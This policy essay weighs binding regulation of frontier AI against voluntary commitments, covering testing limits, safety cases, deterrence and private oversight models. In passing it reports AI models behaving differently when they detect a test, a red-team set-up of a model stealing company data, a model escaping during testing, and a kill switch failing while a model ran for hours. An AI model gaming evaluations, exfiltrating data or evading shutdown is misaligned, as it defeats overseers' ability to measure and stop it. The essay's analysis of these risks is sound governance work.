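Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance, a person outside a nuclear site should face no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of dying from an accident there, and ideally less than 1 in a million. Engineers can estimate such small risks because they know how often pumps and valves fail and can calculate how the failures combine, but there is no comparable theory for large AI models.

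Testing can't easily fill the gap. If a model fails dangerously with probability p in each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5 percent when p is 3/n. So n clean runs can rule out only failure rates above about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Even if all 122 runs in AISI's August 2026 tests had been clean, the true failure rate could still have been about 2.4 percent. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

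Those runs would also have to resemble real use, which is difficult when attackers search for the rare request that gets past the safeguards. Some AI models have also behaved differently when they appeared to detect a test, a problem that does not arise when inspecting a valve.

However, governments do not need to put a number on a risk before regulating it. Britain began licensing civil reactors in 1960, after a fire at the Windscale nuclear site. The first major study to calculate the probability of reactor accidents did not appear until 1975, in the United States. Medicines law still has no single risk limit. Robinson explained in 1968 that officials might license a drug with serious side effects if it treated a more dangerous disease, but refuse one with the same side effects for a trivial complaint. Numbers can also mislead. The MAX's safety analysis relied on an assumption about how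 quickly pilots would react, though Boeing had evidence that this assumption could be wrong.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

A safety case does not need a precise probability, which is one reason researchers have tried to adapt it to AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes how a developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one even if the model behaved badly, or that the model is trustworthy despite being capable of harm.

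Inability is the easiest to show. Goemans and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The developer identifies how a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent each route, and shows that the model fails them even with good tools and expert prompting. This argument was plausible for the models of 2024, but developers could no longer make it for the strongest models by April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks.

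Developers of such models now have to rely on harder arguments. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) considers an AI agent that works inside a company and might leak its secrets. A "red team", people who play the attacker, sets up a model to steal data and measures how often the controls stop it. The argument depends on three claims: the red team has drawn out the model's full ability to steal, the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developer has estimated the remaining risk cautiously. A regulator has good reason to press hard on the second claim, because in the incidents of 2026 developers had wrongly believed that some of their test environments were closed off from the internet.

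*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, another 2025 study led by Clymer, is more quantitative. Red-teamers measure how much effort it takes to get around an AI model's safeguards, and a mathematical model estimates how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. The estimate relies on guesses about how many attackers there are and how determined they would be. The method is still useful because the developer must write those guesses down, where a regulator can dispute them.

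In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work with catastrophic results was very low, though not negligible. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the report and broadly agreed. The pilot and Anthropic's later risk reports resemble safety cases in content, but Anthropic decides what each report must prove and whether the argument is good enough. An offshore operator has to satisfy the HSE on both points before it can start work.

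A regulator that received such reports would have to read them more sceptically than the FAA read Boeing's, and do more of the testing itself. The FAA's own rule is that officials should assess new and safety-critical designs themselves instead of delegating the work. Almost everything about a frontier model is new, so a regulator following that rule could delegate very little.

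## The case for binding rules and the objections to it

The case for binding rules on frontier AI has five premises:

1. Frontier models can seriously harm people outside the companies that develop them.
2. Competition penalises a developer that is careful alone.
3. A developer can withdraw a voluntary promise.
4. The state can write competent rules and enforce them.
5. The benefits of those rules exceed their costs.

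The premises about harm, competition and promises are reasons not to leave safety to developers, but they do not justify a law by themselves, because a bad law could be worse than none. Most of the serious objections therefore concern the state's competence and the cost of its rules.

### Can the courts deal with harm to outsiders?

The break-ins of 2026 are strong evidence that frontier models can harm outsiders. Biological weapons could do far more damage. The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop such weapons. Controls on models can also fail in ordinary ways. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), an automated kill switch did not work on 20 September 2026, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

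One objection is that the law already makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Dickinson argues that general rules on negligence, fraud and contract have handled new technologies for centuries and can handle AI. He may well be right about moderate harm to an identifiable victim.

The threat of a lawsuit deters a developer much less when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. If a developer worth £20 billion causes £500 billion of damage, it can pay at most £20 billion, so the law gives it no financial reason to take the rest into account. Thomas points out that developers will therefore discount a catastrophe. Insurance covers only part of the shortfall. He notes that private insurers offer American nuclear operators policies of just $500 million, and that the government provides a further tier of cover. Courts also usually act after the harm, which is too late in the worst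 cases.

### Why two developers might both cut safety

An example with invented numbers shows how competition can penalise caution. Two developers, A and B, each start with a profit of £100 million. Full safety testing costs £20 million. A developer that cuts testing saves this money and, by releasing its model sooner, takes £40 million of business from a rival that tests fully. But it expects to lose £30 million through accidents, refunds and damage to its reputation.

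| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A earns £80m, B earns £80m | A earns £40m, B earns £110m |
| A cuts testing | A earns £110m, B earns £40m | A earns £70m, B earns £70m |

Developer A earns £30 million more by cutting testing, whatever developer B does. B faces the same choice, so both cut testing and earn £70 million each, although they would have earned £80 million each if neither had. If each developer's cut also causes £100 million of expected damage that outsiders cannot recover, the two companies lose £20 million between them and outsiders lose an expected £200 million.

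If A and B promise each other to test fully, each still gains £30 million by breaking the promise. If a law imposes an expected penalty of £40 million for cutting testing, a developer that cuts alone earns £70 million, compared with £80 million if it tests. One that cuts alongside its rival earns £30 million, compared with £40 million if it tests. Testing is now the better choice in both cases, but the law has to bind both companies. If it binds only A, then A tests and earns £40 million, while B cuts testing and earns £110 million.

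Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagrees. He argued in September that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, as Fladgate reports. In the example, this would mean that accidents cost the developer more than £30 million. If they cost more than £60 million, cutting would not pay and the law would be unnecessary. Customers would have a similar effect if they could tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one, because they would reward the careful company.

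The pauses of 2026 suggest that he is sometimes right, at least after a widely known incident. But even a developer with strong incentives counts only its own losses, not the £100 million that falls on outsiders. There is also evidence that competition has reduced caution. Thomas says OpenAI responded by shortening its safety tests before release, and Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause. Nobody knows the real numbers, which probably differ between companies and from year to year. There is good evidence for the premise that careful companies often lose, but not that they always do.

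### Laws can change too

Anthropic withdrew its pledge, which shows that a developer can take back a promise. A sceptic might reply that legislators also change their minds, as the EU did when it delayed its high-risk rules in 2026.

A law is a firmer commitment than a company policy, though not a permanent one, because changing it takes longer and happens in public. The EU took about eight months to turn its proposed delay into law, and anyone could compare the drafts and lobby against them. A company can change its policy in a day without consulting anyone outside it.

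### Slow laws and the wrong tests

Dickinson makes the strongest case that legislators should not write rules for AI at all. He relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem, which is that the information needed for a good rule is scattered among millions of people, and some of it does not exist until they have to choose. He gives the example of alcohol, where scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good for health after at least a century of research, and asks what hope there is of writing wise laws about generative AI. A legislature that guesses anyway turns its guess into a rule and punishes anyone who departs from it.

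Thresholds and tests written into AI law can go out of date. Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many legal thresholds for powerful models would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. The International AI Safety Report notes that some models can now recognise a test. A statute that prescribed a particular test might therefore end up approving the models that were best at spotting it.

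This is a very good reason not to put tests into a statute, but a much weaker objection to a law that requires developers to give a regulator access, report incidents and make a safety case. Legislators can impose those duties without predicting how models will work in five years, and the regulator can replace a bad test without a new Act. Ball also suggests applying rules to companies instead of individual models. That would avoid some of the problems with thresholds and cover models a company uses only internally.

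Dickinson prefers to let judges develop the law case by case. But judges face the knowledge problem too, and they usually learn of a danger only when somebody sues. Ball shares many of Dickinson's doubts about regulators but rejects lawsuits as the main way to govern AI development, partly because judges and juries with no expertise would write the first standards.

### Whether governments have the expertise

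A binding rule could do harm if the regulator cannot understand a safety case. The regulator may approve whatever it receives, and the public may trust the model more because of the approval.

Ball gives two reasons to expect this. The first is that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and a regulator of AI will probably need to use AI. The second is that politicians underfund agencies even when they support the agencies' work. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on advanced chips. The controls often had support from both parties, but the bureau lacked money and relied on outdated computer systems.

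However, Ball concedes in a footnote that the British and American AI institutes have, by most accounts, hired capable staff, and AISI's record of finding faults in frontier models supports this. Governments can also solve the problem of pay. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* recommends that European governments hire AI experts at close to industry salaries. If 100 specialists each cost £300,000 a year more than ordinary officials (an invented but plausible figure), a levy on developers could easily cover the extra £30 million a year.

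Enforcement is a more serious worry, because passing a rule does not ensure that it is implemented. Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* describes a comparison of 135 countries that found evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of cases where a framework was active. The comparison covers many uses of AI besides frontier models, so it is weak evidence about any particular regulator.

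### Why a large fine may not deter

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if obeying costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In the example of the two developers, full testing costs each company £30 million more than reduced testing. Suppose the fine for reducing testing is £600 million. The figures in the table are invented.

| Chance of detection and a fine | Expected fine | Gain from breaking the rule | Fine needed to remove the gain |
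|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £120m | Loss of £90m | £150m |
| 10% | £60m | Loss of £30m | £300m |
| 5% | £30m | Nothing | £600m |
| 2% | £12m | £18m | £1.5bn |
| 0.5% | £3m | £27m | £6bn |

A fine 20 times the cost of compliance does not deter a company that has a 2 percent chance of being caught. Doubling the fine to £1.2 billion would still leave the company £6 million better off, on average, for breaking the rule. Raising the chance of detection from 2 to 10 percent increases the expected penalty as much as multiplying the fine by five, and is more realistic because laws cap fines. Under a cap of 3 percent of turnover, only a company with at least £50 billion in turnover could receive the £1.5 billion fine needed to cancel the gain from breaking the rule at a 2 percent chance of detection.

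Companies also care about their reputations, and executives may obey a law simply because it is the law. These motives make deterrence stronger than the table shows. But they exist even without fines, so they are a poor reason for weak enforcement.

The AI Act's duty to publish a summary of training content shows how developers may behave when they expect no fine, as in the duty's first year. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* assessed 39 summaries and found that another 20 had not been published. Many of the published summaries were incomplete. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version, so nobody could check which pages they had used. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* likewise criticises the large developers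 and finds open-source developers more transparent. It is too early to tell whether the power to fine will improve compliance.

Anyone can notice when a company hasn't published a summary, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether it skipped safety tests. A regulator of frontier AI therefore needs inspectors, protected whistleblowers and incident reports more than a higher maximum fine.

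### Foreign developers and open models

National law also has limited power over foreign developers, a problem that better staff cannot solve. If Britain's rules drove a foreign developer out of the British market, people in Britain would lose a useful model but remain exposed to anyone abroad who misused it. An open-weight model from a company with no British business would be almost entirely beyond the law's reach.

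The developer's home government may also object. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models from AISI, a senior American official explained that "they're American companies", as ITPro reports.

Control over access to its market gives a government some power over foreign companies. A rule that applies to every model sold in the EU binds American and European developers alike, so neither gains an advantage there by cutting safety. But the size of the market limits this power. A developer that earns £20 million in Britain will leave if a separate British test costs £30 million, but will probably stay if the same test also satisfies the EU. Britain therefore has good reason to design its tests jointly with regulators in larger markets.

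The objection holds for open-weight models from developers who want nothing from Britain or the EU. For these models, governments need international agreements and better defences. But that is no reason to exempt the developers they can reach, which include most of the companies involved in the break-ins of 2026.

### What rules have done to release dates

Rules can also delay models that would benefit people. Fortune (2025) made this complaint when OpenAI's video tool Sora was unavailable in the EU and Britain. It also blamed Europe's strict laws for delays to products from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. Such delays can be more than an inconvenience, since a hospital may have to wait for a better diagnostic tool, and a company may have to defend its network without a model that its attackers already have.

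The best evidence is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. The researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared availability in the United States, the EU and Britain, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain.

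The study tentatively attributes 56 of its 68 cases of delay or non-release to regulation, and nine to factors such as a shortage of computing power or language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially as applied to training on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or video seemed to face more obstacles than text models.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release in the study, although Euronews (2026) notes that people often cite the Act as a reason why products reach Europe late. This finding does not show that the Act is harmless, because its duties on general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

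The percentages don't measure how long people waited or how much they lost. Britain always had access to the top-ranked model at the same time as the United States. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while that model was ranked first, although software developers there could use it from the start. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU, much more than the average for the four companies. Delays became less common over time, and the study found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026.

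The study covers only four companies, relies on public explanations and has not been peer reviewed. It is good evidence that regulation can delay models, but weak evidence about what an enforced safety law would do. A compulsory 30-day test would cause some delay by design. The study also suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

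Whether binding rules are worth their cost depends largely on the chance of a serious accident. If licensing cost £1 billion a year, including delays, and halved the chance of an accident that would cost £100 billion, it would pay for itself if the chance without licensing were above 2 percent a year. If incident reporting cost £20 million a year and reduced the chance by a tenth, it would pay for itself above 0.2 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real chance well, but people who disagree about the danger could still agree on the cheaper rule.

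### Ball's alternative to a central regulator

Ball's main objection is that a central regulator would itself be open to capture, because it would depend on developers for expertise. He worries even more about capture by other industries. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, among others, and a single regulator would give them all one place to lobby. They might persuade it, for example, to require a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with their work.

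That could be bad for the public, but it would not be regulatory capture in the sense used here, because the regulated companies would not benefit.

Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. In return, certified developers would be protected from negligence claims and similar lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission revoked a body's licence, every developer that body had certified would lose this protection. This rule is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body.

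The threat might be too drastic to use. If a private body failed to supervise one of its six companies, a commission could hesitate to remove protection from the other five, which had been careful. Thomas adds that Ball wants specialised bodies with few members, where companies would put little pressure on one another.

A more basic problem is that joining is voluntary, so a developer that would gain more from cutting safety than from the legal protection can stay out. The protection also does not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as an escape during testing. That exclusion is sensible, but it means the plan's main reward has little to do with the break-ins of 2026. The commission would also attract lobbyists, although Ball would limit this by denying it broad power to write rules.

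### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose making private oversight compulsory. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would have to pay for such oversight. In their example, the government wants to stop people from using frontier models to make biological weapons. It appoints a group of experts and sets a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed testing company. To get a licence, a testing company must convince the experts that its methods give high confidence that a model will not help people make these weapons. The experts check its results from time to time and can suspend or revoke the licence.

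The testing companies would compete on price and efficiency, while the government decided how much safety they had to achieve. This could attract investment into better tests. It could also help regulate foreign developers, because several countries could license the same testing company without agreeing on identical rules.

The plan suits an industry with hundreds of companies better than frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators. With 12 developers and six testing companies of equal size, each testing company would have two customers and would lose half its income if one left over a harsh report. Metcalf's warning that powerful incumbents can exploit safety rules seems especially relevant because the incumbents would choose who enforced the rules.

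LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the same objection to several American proposals, and would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money, so it has a better reason to be strict than a testing company does. But the nuclear industry's experience suggests that private insurers could not cover the largest disasters.

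Competition between testing companies could also be weak. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, points out that a private regulator with access to a developer's secrets might need expensive security, which would make it harder for new regulators to start. Thomas argues that the government would have to run its own tests to find out whether the private tests worked, so it would still need the expertise the market was meant to supply.

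Hadfield and Clark themselves cite the credit-rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings about lax oversight, and say that their model cannot make up for a lack of political will. The government would remove most of the conflict of interest if it assigned testing companies to developers and paid the testers from a levy. This would sacrifice some price competition, which matters less than honest results.

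California is trying a milder version. In September 2026 it passed laws that set up a register of AI auditors and a voluntary government credential for independent verifiers. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, companies do not need an audit to do business in the state, though one can help reduce their liability. A bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

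### Protecting a regulator from capture

Ball is right that a public regulator needs protection from the companies it regulates. Several safeguards could make capture harder and easier to detect.

If public money or a compulsory levy funded the regulator, a developer could not punish it by withholding payment. The law should set the levy by a formula, so that the regulator need not negotiate its budget with the companies. Ministers could still be tempted to cut the budget after industry complains, but setting it for several years at a time would make this harder.

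The people who test models should be separate from the people who decide what to do about the results. In Britain, AISI could publish its findings and a new regulator could make the decisions, as the Commons business committee proposes. The public could then see if the regulator ignored a serious finding.

Limits on staff movement would reduce conflicts of interest. California's new rules prohibit an auditor from assigning someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person had significant responsibility at the same company for what is being audited. Ball would consider making staff of the private bodies he proposes sell their shares in AI companies, and capping the proportion who come from the industry. These rules would make hiring harder, because few people understand frontier models. A five-year ban on returning to industry would probably put off many good engineers, but a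 paid break of six or 12 months might not.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* proposed giving a public interest group the right to see all the information the regulator sees, to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and to go to court if the regulator fails to enforce the law. For AI, a consumer group or trade union could read a developer's safety case and challenge it if it was weak. Such a rule would have made it much harder to hold developer-only workshops on the EU code.

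Full access would be risky where a safety case describes how to make a weapon, so the group would need security-cleared staff and the money to employ them. Companies could also try to capture the group, so Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting rival groups compete for the role.

Finally, the regulator should publish its drafts, the companies' comments and its reasons for each change. A charge of capture would then be much easier to judge than it has been for the Bletchley summit. Each rule should also have a review date, because some tests will turn out to be useless. A review is safer than automatic expiry, which would let companies get rid of a good rule by delaying its renewal.

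### Three ways to arrange the rules

Governments can rely on commitments alone, back them with a law, or require a licence.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments alone | Developers publish promises and decide how to keep them | Precise promises, outside checks and customers or staff who punish a breach | Developers withdraw when a promise becomes expensive |
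| Commitments with a legal fallback | Developers choose their safety measures; the law guarantees access and incident reports, and a regulator can impose measures if theirs fall short | A clear trigger, a regulator ready to act and a good chance of detection | The regulator never uses its power |
| Full licensing | Developers need approval before they train or release the most capable models | Reliable tests, many expert staff, quick decisions and a right of appeal | Long delays, barriers for small developers, or approval without real scrutiny |

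Voluntary commitments alone can work when a breach would cost a developer more than it saves. In the example of the two developers, customers and staff would have to impose an extra loss of more than £30 million on a developer that broke its commitment. They can do this only if they learn of the breach, so voluntary commitments still need outside testers with reliable access.

Voluntary commitments can be backed by law and still keep much of their flexibility. Ayres and Braithwaite recommended that regulators start with persuasion and, if a company does not cooperate, move to warnings, penalties and finally the loss of its licence. Persuasion works better when both sides know these sanctions can follow. For example, the law could let a developer design its own tests but require it to give AISI access 30 days before release. If the tests missed a serious danger, the regulator could order better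 ones and delay the release.

This would require less of the British state than licensing, since AISI already does much of the testing. Some developers might accept it. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*, OpenAI has suggested that Britain adopt AI-specific rules and give AISI a central role. The most likely cause of failure is political, because a minister who wants a developer's investment may always find a reason to wait. The law should therefore let the regulator act without a minister's permission.

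Licensing gives the strongest protection if it works, and it once had support within the industry. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But a regulator has to know when to refuse a licence, which is more practical for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, than for a model's safety in general. A government could begin with the fallback and add licences for these dangers as its tests improve.
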